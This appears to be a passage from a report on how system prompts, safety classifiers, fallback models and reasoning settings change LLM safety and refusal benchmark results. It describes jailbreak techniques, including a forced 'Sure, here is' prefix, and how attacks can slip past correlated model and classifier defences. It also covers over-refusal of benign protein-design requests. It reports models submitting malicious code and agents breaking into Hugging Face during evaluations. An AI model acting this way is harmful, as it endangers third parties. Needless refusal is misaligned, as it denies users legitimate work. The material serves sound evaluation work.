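| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 19% | 34% |
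| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2 70B | 12% | 4% | 7% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 11% | 15% |

The "safe" prompt asked for safety and helpfulness, while the "helpful" one mentioned only helpfulness. The helpful prompt also reduced compliance, and for Llama 3 8B it did so almost as much as the safe one. Neither SPLX nor SAFE-Teen included a prompt without safety instructions, so some of the improvement in those tests could have come from having any prompt.

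System prompts also affect rankings. In their main comparison of 56 models, Xie and colleagues used no system prompt for most models but told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen models that they were helpful assistants. The score differences between those models and the rest therefore include a prompt effect of unknown size.

Other settings changed the score more than the system prompt did. When the researchers left out the special markers that separate the user's text from the model's, Llama 2 7B's compliance rose from 14% to 44%, but neither Llama 3 model became more compliant. A tester running downloaded weights could easily leave these markers out by mistake. Forcing each answer to begin with "Sure, here is", which is a form of attack, raised compliance by 19 to 58 percentage points.

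A low compliance rate can be misleading, however, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on both safe and unsafe requests to find out whether prompts improve a model's judgment or simply make it refuse more. They used two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating accuracy from caution:

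d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts each share to a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at refusing unsafe requests without also refusing safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

The researchers compared vague prompts with explicit ones that also told the model what to do when unsure. On average, c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ did not change by a statistically significant amount (2.36 to 2.41). The formulas imply that, with the explicit prompts, a model with these average values would refuse 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%. The evidence is weaker for the three proprietary models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because the researchers tested each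 on only 28 to 30 requests.

A blunt system prompt can make models refuse much more often. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave five models 36 protein-design requests, five times each, under different system prompts. A third of the requests were benign, a third borderline and a third dual-use, meaning the work could also help someone cause harm. The table shows the share of all answers that were refusals.

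| Model | No prompt | Told the user is a credentialed researcher | Told to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |

Nova Pro went from refusing nothing to refusing 86.7% of requests, more than Claude Sonnet. Not all of that increase was a safety gain. Borderline and dual-use requests made up only 66.7% of the total, so even if Nova Pro refused all of them, it must also have refused at least 60% of the benign ones.

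Claude's refusal rates hardly changed. Anthropic's API marked most of the refusals as filtered content, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign that a filter outside the model had blocked the requests. Changing the model's instructions would have little effect on such a filter.

Safety prompts can also cause unnecessary refusals when the request includes an image. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL with one safety prompt refused 43.7% of the harmless questions in one set. The safety prompts tested in the paper produced limited and inconsistent gains on harmful requests.

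### Is it fair to test without a prompt?

A developer could object that a test without a system prompt measures a product nobody was meant to use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that many of the model's behaviors are defaults that users and developers can change, and that the Model Spec covers the model rather than the whole product. The objection is strongest for SPLX's business-alignment category, because the model could hardly have passed without being told what business it was in. It also applies in part to SAFE-Teen, since a company that builds a chatbot for teenagers can tell the model that its users are teenagers.

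OpenAI's API lets developers ship apps with no system prompt, but neither SPLX nor the Model Spec gives a figure to support the usual claim that many do. A prompt with no safety instructions is probably more common than no prompt at all. The developer of a recipe app, for example, may describe its tone and the format of its ingredient lists without mentioning self-harm. Tests that compare no prompt with a safety prompt leave out this middle case, and the SORRY-Bench results suggest that its score could be close to either.

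The case for testing without a system prompt is stronger when the concern is deliberate misuse. An attacker with an API account writes the system prompt as well as the user message, and has no reason to include safety instructions. Testing with an empty prompt may even understate the risk, because an attacker can use the prompt to encourage harmful answers. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 readily obeyed such prompts. A teenager using a finished app can't change its system prompt, so a failure rate measured without one can't show how often the app would fail them.

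## What do safety classifiers add, and which figures include them?

A safety classifier only screens a model's inputs and outputs, while a system prompt tries to change what the model writes. A classifier can therefore cut harmful output sharply without making the model itself any safer. In the safety report of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek found that under jailbreak attack, 85.9% of its R1 model's answers were unsafe without the company's filters and 4.3% with them.

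### How a classifier decides

An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers, so it has to predict what the answer would contain. An output classifier checks the answer, either while the model writes it or afterwards. Many classifiers score how likely the text is to be harmful, and the company chooses the threshold above which the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests.

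Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. The rates in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 (95%) | 19,980 (2%) | 4.5% |
| High | 800 (80%) | 1,998 (0.2%) | 29% |

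A test that contains only harmful prompts would make a low threshold look better, because it wouldn't show how many legitimate requests the classifiers block. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose to err on the side of blocking cybersecurity requests because the model was better at hacking than earlier ones. Anthropic expected the classifiers to stop some legitimate work. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking.

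Classifiers also cover only certain topics. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers covered some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers). DeepSeek's filters cover a wider range, including drugs, hate speech, gambling tips and promises a chatbot can't keep, such as an offer to phone the user.

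Companies can change these limits without changing the model's weights. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards after release, which substantially reduced false positives, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.

### Did the model refuse, or did the system block the request?

A user who gets no help can't easily tell whether the model refused or the system around it blocked the request. Only the model's refusal would carry over to someone running downloaded weights.

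*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, March 2026) counts model-level and system-level refusals separately for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. A refusal is model-level if the model wrote text declining the request, and system-level if the service returned an error or nothing at all. The benchmark has 6,802 test cases across seven tasks, three that ask for text and four that ask for images.

GPT-5 refused far more often than Gemini on every task. On the text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model and most of Gemini's came from the system. On the image tasks, every refusal by either product was a system-level block. Even with those blocks, GPT-5 produced harmful output in 26% to 35% of cases on the image tasks, compared with 6% to 13% on the text tasks. Gemini did so in 44% to 54% of cases for images and 27% to 36% for text, although the researchers used different Gemini models for the two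 sets of tasks.

These counts can't predict what would happen with the filters off, because when a filter stops a prompt before it reaches Gemini, we don't learn whether Gemini would have refused it too. Lee and colleagues identified model-level refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" in the first 20 characters. This method could also misclassify some filter blocks as model refusals, because a company can program its filter to return the same kind of phrase.

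The same uncertainty applies to Meta AI's 5% attack success rate in Steel and colleagues' audit. To resolve it, testers need the company to report which stage stopped each refused request, as OpenAI did for the firms that tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra.

### How 20% becomes 4%

Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks to a model with its classifier off, and 20 succeed. With the classifier on, the system stops 16 of those 20, or 80%. The product's attack success rate is:

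0.20 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.04

Both 20% and 4% are correct. The developer might publish the rate for the model while an outside tester measures the rate for the product, or vice versa.

The calculation works only if the 80% is the share of attacks caught among those that get past the model. A developer might instead know that its classifier catches 80 of all 100 attacks, including many that the model would have refused anyway. The result then depends on how many of the 20 attacks the classifier misses are also among the 20 that get past the model.

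| Attacks that beat both | Product's attack success rate | Relationship between the two protections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | The classifier catches everything the model lets through |
| 4 | 4% | Their failures are unrelated |
| 12 | 12% | Attacks that beat the model tend to beat the classifier |
| 20 | 20% | The classifier adds nothing against these attacks |

If *m* is the share of attacks that beat the model, *c* is the share that the classifier misses, and φ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure, then:

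product's rate = *mc* + φ√[*m*(1 − *m*)*c*(1 − *c*)]

With both shares at 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16φ. A correlation of 0.5 raises the product's failure rate from 4% to 12%, even though neither protection is weaker on its own.

The model's and the classifier's failures are likely to be somewhat correlated when a prompt hides its purpose well enough to mislead both, or when the two are closely related. For example, DeepSeek uses its V3 model to review R1's answers and built both on the same base model, so they could fail on the same prompts. An output classifier may do better than the formula predicts with φ at zero, because it checks harmful text that the model has already produced.

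A catch rate for one kind of attack is even harder to convert into a product's failure rate. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked more than 99% of uses of the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the models. If that technique made up a tenth of all attacks and the classifier stopped half of the rest, it would stop about 55% of attacks overall.

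### DeepSeek's two sets of figures for R1

DeepSeek's "risk control system" first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to V3, along with 11 safety standards, and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to withdraw the exchange. The system therefore misses any unsafe exchange in which the user's message matches no keyword.

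The company tested R1 with 1,120 questions on sensitive subjects, half in Chinese and half in English. It then combined the questions at random with jailbreak templates from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o graded each answer as unsafe, rejected or safe, where "safe" means a relevant answer with suitable cautions. The last column here is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Configuration | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe answer |
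|---|---|---|---|
| R1, plain questions | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| With risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| R1, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| With risk control | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

Risk control reduced unsafe answers by about two thirds on plain questions and by 95% on jailbreaks. With it on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked directly. DeepSeek doesn't explain why. The jailbreak templates may have contained more of the listed keywords, and it may also have helped that V3's instructions specifically warn about jailbreaks. Either way, the filter wasn't vulnerable to these attacks the way R1 was. But the test used a fixed set of templates, so the 4.3% unsafe rate on jailbreaks may not hold for attackers who adapt to the filter.

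Most of the additional rejections replaced unsafe answers. The share of safe answers fell by five points on plain questions and by about four on jailbreaks. Since every question was about a sensitive subject, these figures don't measure how often the filter interrupts ordinary conversations.

Someone who downloads R1 gets the weights but not the keyword list or the reviewing step, which run on DeepSeek's servers. Rates like 25.2% and 85.9% therefore apply to testers of the downloaded model and to customers of any company that hosts R1 without its own filters. DeepSeek advises developers to add similar controls. Its report includes the instructions it gives V3 but describes the keyword list only in general terms.

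DeepSeek's figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models include whatever external controls those companies applied. Under jailbreak attack, o1 gave unsafe answers 12.1% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.2%. R1 looks better than both with its risk control and much worse without it. Only the comparison with risk control is between one service and another, and DeepSeek had no figures for its rivals' models alone.

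Its summary of six public benchmarks is less informative. R1's average safety score is 95.0 with risk control and 85.9 without, but the difference comes entirely from HarmBench, where removing risk control lowers the score from 89.3 to 35.0. The other five benchmarks have a single score each, and DeepSeek took four of them from an outside leaderboard, HELM. Some of the scores in the "with risk control" average may therefore come from tests without it.

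In another test, across 50 languages, DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1 scored 74.2% alone and 85.9% with risk control. A system that rejected every question would score 80%, which is higher than R1's score without risk control.

### The cost to legitimate research

RefusalBench, which found in its system-prompt experiment that Claude's refusals barely changed, also measured how blocking affects legitimate work. In its main test, in May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent each of 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models five times, with the same system prompt. The prompts form 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set share a task but have different targets: an unflagged human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism (dual-use).

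Overall refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The table shows some of the models that refused most.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
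| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

Weidener and colleagues concluded that the spread is concentrated in Anthropic's access path, including any filters, rather than in its models' weights. That can't explain the full 94.5-point spread, since the models at both ends come from other companies. They estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Claude models as for the rest, after adjusting for task and risk level. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for similar answers from the same model, runs from 5.7 to 78.

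They inferred the cause from the pattern of refusals, without testing the weights separately. They found that 99.8% of Claude's refusals had the reason code "safety policy", but their grading rules assigned that code automatically to any response the service marked as filtered, which weakens this evidence. The close match between Claude models is more persuasive. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave different outcomes in only six of 703 matched trials, which a shared filter explains more easily than two rounds of training. Confirming the cause would require running the same checkpoint with the filter off.

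The downside of refusals is clearest on the benign prompts, which concern human proteins with no biosecurity flags. The three older Claude models refused about a third of these prompts, while Opus 4.7 refused three quarters. Opus 4.7 didn't catch any more dual-use requests, since the older models already refused them all. Whether Anthropic had changed the filter or the model, researchers who moved to the newer version had more of their ordinary requests refused.

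Refusals are especially disruptive when an AI agent runs a series of steps, because one refusal can stop the whole job. Across the four Claude models, refusal rates for benign requests were 10.1% for structure prediction, 33.9% for designing a protein that binds to a target, and 48.3% for sequence design. If refusals at each step were independent, a project that needed all three would finish only about 31% of the time (0.899 × 0.661 × 0.517).

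Grok 4.20 distinguished best between the benign and dual-use prompts, although it answered 18.3% of the dual-use ones. Some of those answers may have been appropriate, because the prompts described plausible research. On 15 other prompts with an openly harmful aim, Grok, Kimi, GPT-5.5 and all four Claude models refused every time, while Llama refused once in 75 attempts. Models evidently did not need a very high refusal rate on benign work to stop the most obvious misuse.

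### When a weaker model answers instead

Some classifiers send a flagged request to another model instead of blocking it. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, could answer it. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this complicated independent tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. On the API, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the tester had enabled the fallback to Opus. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable alone, while others scored the service as customers would experience it, including refusals and substitutions.

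A fallback also changes the earlier arithmetic. Suppose the classifier diverts 80 of 100 attacks to the fallback model, which complies with 10% of them, and the main model complies with 20% of the remaining 20. The fallback contributes eight successes and the main model four, so the attack success rate is 12%, rather than the 4% from the main model alone. The fallback's answers may be much less dangerous because it has less knowledge, but a simple count of successful attacks gives them the same weight as the main model's.

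This seems to have mattered for Fable 5.1. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. The post also reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 percentage points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Which system-card figures include classifiers

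Anthropic and OpenAI generally test models with classifiers off to find out what the models can do or how well their training works, and with classifiers on to find out how well the safeguards work.

| Test | Classifiers |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, weapons and autonomy | Off |
| Mythos 5.1, harmful requests | Off, including on claude.ai |
| Fable 5.1, attacks on its cybersecurity safeguards | On |
| Mythos 5, hacking ability | Off |
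| Fable 5, hacking ability | On, with fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, main content and jailbreak tests | Off |
| GPT-6 Astra, protections for minors | On |
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaking by outside firms | On |

Including safety classifiers in a test can change the results substantially. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but performed similarly to Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answered once the classifiers detected a hacking task. Mythos 5's scores therefore overstate what the public could use, but anyone who tested only Fable 5 would have seriously underestimated the underlying model's abilities.

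Some customers get configurations between these extremes, with some safeguards relaxed and others not. Anthropic relaxes its biology and cybersecurity safeguards through separate programs for approved organizations, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In September, the cybersecurity program did not yet cover Mythos 5.1. An approved biology lab might therefore have looser biology limits but the usual ones on hacking.

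Anthropic also runs Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, on Mythos 5.1. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use it without qualifying for Mythos itself, but they get the more permissive model only through that product. OpenAI planned a similar division for Astra. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a group of testers would get Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and access through a program called Daybreak Blue would follow.

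### Tests with the safeguards off

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cybersecurity safeguards off. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the model took harmful actions against a real software project, including submitting malicious code. The institute said no harm resulted.

This result shows what the model could do, and did not refuse to do, without cybersecurity classifiers. It is relevant to any use of the model without those safeguards, whether by Anthropic staff, testers with special access, or someone who stole the weights. It does not estimate how often Fable 5 would do the same for a member of the public, because Fable's classifiers might have stopped the task or passed it to Opus 4.8.

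It also does not show that they would have. A classifier built to detect users asking for help with hacking may miss a model that starts an attack on its own during a legitimate task. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that same month, OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. A developer could support such a conclusion with a figure by replaying the scenario many times in a closed environment, with the same checkpoint and tools, and reporting how often the attack succeeds with the classifiers on and off.

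## Do reasoning settings change safety results?

Reasoning settings can change safety results, but not in a consistent direction. The effect depends on the model, the requests, and whether the tester grades the reasoning as well as the answer. Two settings of one product can also be two separately trained models.

### The settings a tester may meet

The simplest setting turns reasoning on or off, as in the open Qwen3 models. Other models offer levels of effort, and higher levels make them reason for longer. Product names are a poor guide to these settings, so a tester could wrongly assume that a model called "Instant" does not reason. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant runs in ChatGPT at a low reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 Instant can reason before some responses and not others.

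Turning reasoning on or off can also change other parts of the configuration. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", notes that the switch can alter the template around the user's message. The effort levels of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have a similar problem. To isolate reasoning, the researchers capped the number of reasoning tokens and kept the weights and template fixed.

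"Pro" versions typically make several attempts at a question in parallel and produce one answer from them. OpenAI published no results for o1 pro in its o1 card, and it generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's. Whether they are good proxies depends partly on how the pro version combines its attempts. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time, and its pro version makes three independent attempts. If the pro version follows the majority, it complies 10.4% of the time. If it always picks the most detailed answer, and any harmful answer is more detailed than a refusal, it complies 48.8% of the time.

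With automatic routing, as in ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, the user doesn't need to choose a setting at all.

### Why reasoning could help or hurt

Reasoning lets a model check a request against its safety rules. For example, a jailbreak might hide a request for malware inside a short story. A model that answers immediately could continue the story, while one that first works out what the user wants might detect the request. Some developers train models to reason about written safety principles before they answer.

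Reasoning also makes models better at difficult tasks, including harmful ones. When a model complies with a harmful request, the instructions it gives may be more accurate and easier to follow. A test that counts only refusals would not measure this difference.

People may also be able to read the model's reasoning. A model asked how to make a poison could list the steps in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. A tester who grades only the answer would record a refusal, even though anyone who can see the reasoning would have the steps.

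### Experiments that change the reasoning

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) compared four open models with reasoning on and off. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. For each prompt, they generated 32 answers in each mode and recorded whether the model refused more than half the time.

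Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same outcome in both modes, depending on the model and prompt set. Where reasoning changed the outcome, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both sets, so reasoning mostly changed how cautious the models were. Gupta and Tanwisuth found much the same for explicit system prompts.

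The effect may be small partly because the outcome is largely determined before these models write any reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from a model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Its balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and compliance equally, was between 76% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, but most of those switches had no significant effect on the answer.

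*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the reasoning a larger role. When the researchers generated several answers from the same reasoning text, the answers varied much less in whether they refused. The researchers concluded that models don't decide whether to refuse solely before reasoning begins. The two findings are compatible if the opening of the reasoning can still change the outcome but the rest seldom does.

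Ri and colleagues also started the models' reasoning with a short reminder to consider safety. Olmo's compliance with harmful prompts fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but its refusal rate for harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. In the signal-detection terms used for system prompts, Olmo became slightly better at telling the two kinds of request apart (d′ rose from about 0.26 to 0.53) and much more likely to refuse either kind (c fell from about 0.67 to −0.24).

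In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that whether thinking made a model safer or riskier depended on the model's size. They gave Qwen3 models harmful requests with thinking on and off, and graded how risky and how usable the answers were. Thinking made the mid-sized models safer, but it made the smallest model and the largest, which has 235 billion parameters, riskier. Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's result to an "always-help" tendency, in which a capable model finds a legitimate purpose for a harmful request. But they tested only one model of that size, so the cause could instead be how its developer trained it.

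In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers kept reasoning on and varied its length from 100 to 16,000 tokens across 12 open models. If a model stopped early, they added "Wait," to keep it going. They graded the answers and the reasoning separately. The table gives examples of how often the models resisted each attack as reasoning length increased.

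| Attack | Grading the answer | Grading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document | About 35% to 75% (QwQ-32B) | About 90% to below 20% (R1-Qwen-14B) |
| Attempts to extract a secret from the prompt | About 60% to 80% (QwQ-32B) | Down by roughly 60% (R1-Qwen-14B) |
| Harmful requests | About 70% throughout (Qwen3-8B) | Down by 20% to 40% (several models) |

Longer reasoning helped most when the prompt contained an explicit rule, such as an instruction to ignore any other commands in a document. Wu and colleagues suggest that it helps less with harmful requests because these are more ambiguous and give the model less to reason from.

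Longer reasoning partly explains the decline in the last column, because each extra token is another chance of failure, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. If every token had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of introducing harmful content, about 1% of 100-token reasoning texts and 80% of 16,000-token ones would contain some. The harm depends on who can see the text. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide their models' full reasoning, while open models show it. Hiding it doesn't remove every risk, because a model that uses tools while it reasons could take a harmful action before it writes an answer.

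Results for Qwen3-8B depend heavily on the test. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning made the model more compliant, mostly on jailbreaks. Gao and colleagues, using harmful requests from public collections, found that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer. Wu and colleagues found almost no change as Qwen3-8B's reasoning grew longer. But their shortest setting allowed 100 tokens of reasoning, and if early reasoning determines the outcome, the next 15,900 tokens would have little effect.

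Wu and colleagues and Ri and colleagues both tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, but they also used different graders and generation settings. On SORRY-Bench, the set of unsafe requests that Xie and colleagues developed, the model refused about 70% of requests in Wu and colleagues' tests but only 48.5% in Ri and colleagues'. That gap is larger than many of the effects researchers hope to find by changing the reasoning.

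All three comparisons used open models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) includes commercial models, and compares Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 with thinking on and off. However, it measures how much dubious sources influence a model's answers, not whether the model helps with harmful requests. Thinking made Haiku less easily influenced overall, but it did not help any of the models tested distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones.

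### GPT-5's fast and reasoning models

In ChatGPT, choosing between a quick answer and a reasoned one has often meant choosing between models. OpenAI later called GPT-5's fast model GPT-5 Instant and its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives scores on the same tests for both models and their successors. The August 15 version of Instant was ChatGPT's default model until OpenAI updated it on October 3.

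The table shows the percentage of answers without prohibited content. All rows except StrongREJECT, the jailbreak test, come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which use deliberately difficult conversations.

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 68.3% | 85.0% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 96.7% |
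| Non-violent crime | 70.0% | 80.7% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Violent crime | 78.3% | 86.2% | 95.4% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Harassment | 68.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 83.6% | 74.7% |
| Hate | 74.0% | 80.6% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 83.9% |
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 46.6% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 81.2% | 94.5% | 78.5% |

In August, the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, had better safety scores than Instant on StrongREJECT and in 12 of the 13 benchmark categories, and tied in the other. Seven weeks later, the updated Instant scored better than GPT-5 Thinking in six categories, including mental health, where it led by 48 points. With GPT-5.1, Instant led in seven categories and Thinking in four.

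Reasoning alone can't explain these reversals. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, and the October version of Instant improved most on mental health. The scores compare two models with different training, so they don't measure how changing the amount of reasoning would affect either one. GPT-5.1 Instant can also reason, so it doesn't provide a no-reasoning baseline.

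Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that OpenAI gives "vanishingly little detail" about what the benchmarks test beyond the category names. The addendum also omits the number of conversations in each category, so readers can't calculate margins of error for the smaller gaps.

### From two models to one product

A ChatGPT user who leaves the choice to the router gets a mixture of the two models. If the router sends a share *s* of the test prompts to the reasoning model, and sends them at random, the product's failure rate is:

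product's rate = *s* × reasoning model's rate + (1 − *s*) × fast model's rate

OpenAI's scores give each model's failure rates, but the addendum doesn't include the routing shares, so the next table uses assumed shares of 20% and 60%.

| Test and version of Instant | Instant | Thinking | Product, 20% to Thinking | Product, 60% to Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, August | 31.7% | 2.6% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
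| StrongREJECT, October | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 7.6% |
| Mental health, August | 74.9% | 53.4% | 70.6% | 62.0% |
| Mental health, October | 5.6% | 53.4% | 15.2% | 34.3% |

Reporting only the reasoning model's 2.6% failure rate on StrongREJECT would have greatly understated the product's failure rate at either share. On the October mental health test, the product does worse when more prompts go to the reasoning model.

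This matters because a company can use routing as a safety measure. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and in the addendum it mentions sending them to "specific safer models" as a possible further step. For a person in distress, the reasoning model was safer on this benchmark in August, but the fast model was safer in October. Because the benchmark consists of difficult cases, its scores don't show how often either model failed real users.

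A real router doesn't choose at random, so knowing the exact share of prompts it sends to each model isn't enough to determine the product's failure rate. The August StrongREJECT scores illustrate this, assuming that 60% of prompts go to Thinking and that each model always responds to a given prompt in the same way. If the router sent Thinking every prompt that Instant would have failed, the product would fail at most 2.6% of the time. If it sent Thinking only prompts that Instant would have handled safely, the product would fail at least 31.7% of the time. To measure the product's rate, a tester has to run the prompts through the product with the router on.

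The share of prompts sent to the reasoning model also has to be measured on the test prompts. If ChatGPT sent 20% of all questions to the reasoning model, it might send most jailbreaks there, because they tend to be long and complicated, or very few, because many look like requests for fiction.

### What does a default setting measure?

Developers often use different reasoning settings for different parts of the same system card. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6's safety tests in August 2026 at the lowest setting but ran the capability tests at maximum effort, to find the upper limit of what the models could do. It also rated GPT-5.5 Instant's hacking ability at a setting called xhigh, well above the low effort that users get. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability, so the company added safeguards.

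Testing at maximum effort is a cautious way to measure capabilities. Testing refusals at the lowest setting reflects typical use but isn't necessarily cautious, because three of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested complied with harmful requests more often with reasoning on. If a commercial model did the same, safety tests at low effort would miss some of the harmful answers given to users who choose a higher setting. Readers also can't treat a refusal rate from one setting and a hacking score from the other as results for the same configuration.

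OpenAI's main card for GPT-5.6 shows performance as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. Similar curves for refusals and jailbreaks would let outside testers compare their results with the point closest to their own setting. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 only with reasoning enabled, so a score with reasoning off would describe a configuration customers can't use.

Outside testers often leave the API's default reasoning setting in place. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots this way, through OpenRouter and without a system prompt. In 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped suggesting help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept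 suggesting it through an average of 9.94 refusals.

These results come from running each model at the API's default reasoning level in September 2026. A default can include some reasoning, and the amount may differ between models. Nepal and colleagues list the settings in a supplement, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the default from other differences between the models. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one gave up sooner, and a change in the default could have contributed. Running both versions at the same effort level would help to check this.

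Nepal and colleagues warn that consumer apps may use different reasoning modes. Companies have practical reasons to choose different defaults. A chat app has to answer many simple questions quickly, often for people who pay nothing, so a low reasoning setting or a router saves time and money. API customers pay for the tokens they use and can choose a level that suits their application. For example, a long wait for a better answer might be acceptable in a coding service but not in a customer-service bot.

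Output limits can also affect results. On many APIs, reasoning tokens count toward the maximum length of a reply, so a model that reasons for too long can reach the limit before it answers. Nepal and colleagues set a limit of 5,000 tokens, and about 1% of replies contained no text. They don't give the cause, and they left those replies out of their analysis of what the chatbots said. If a test counted every empty reply as harmless, a higher reasoning setting could appear safer only because the model failed to finish more often.

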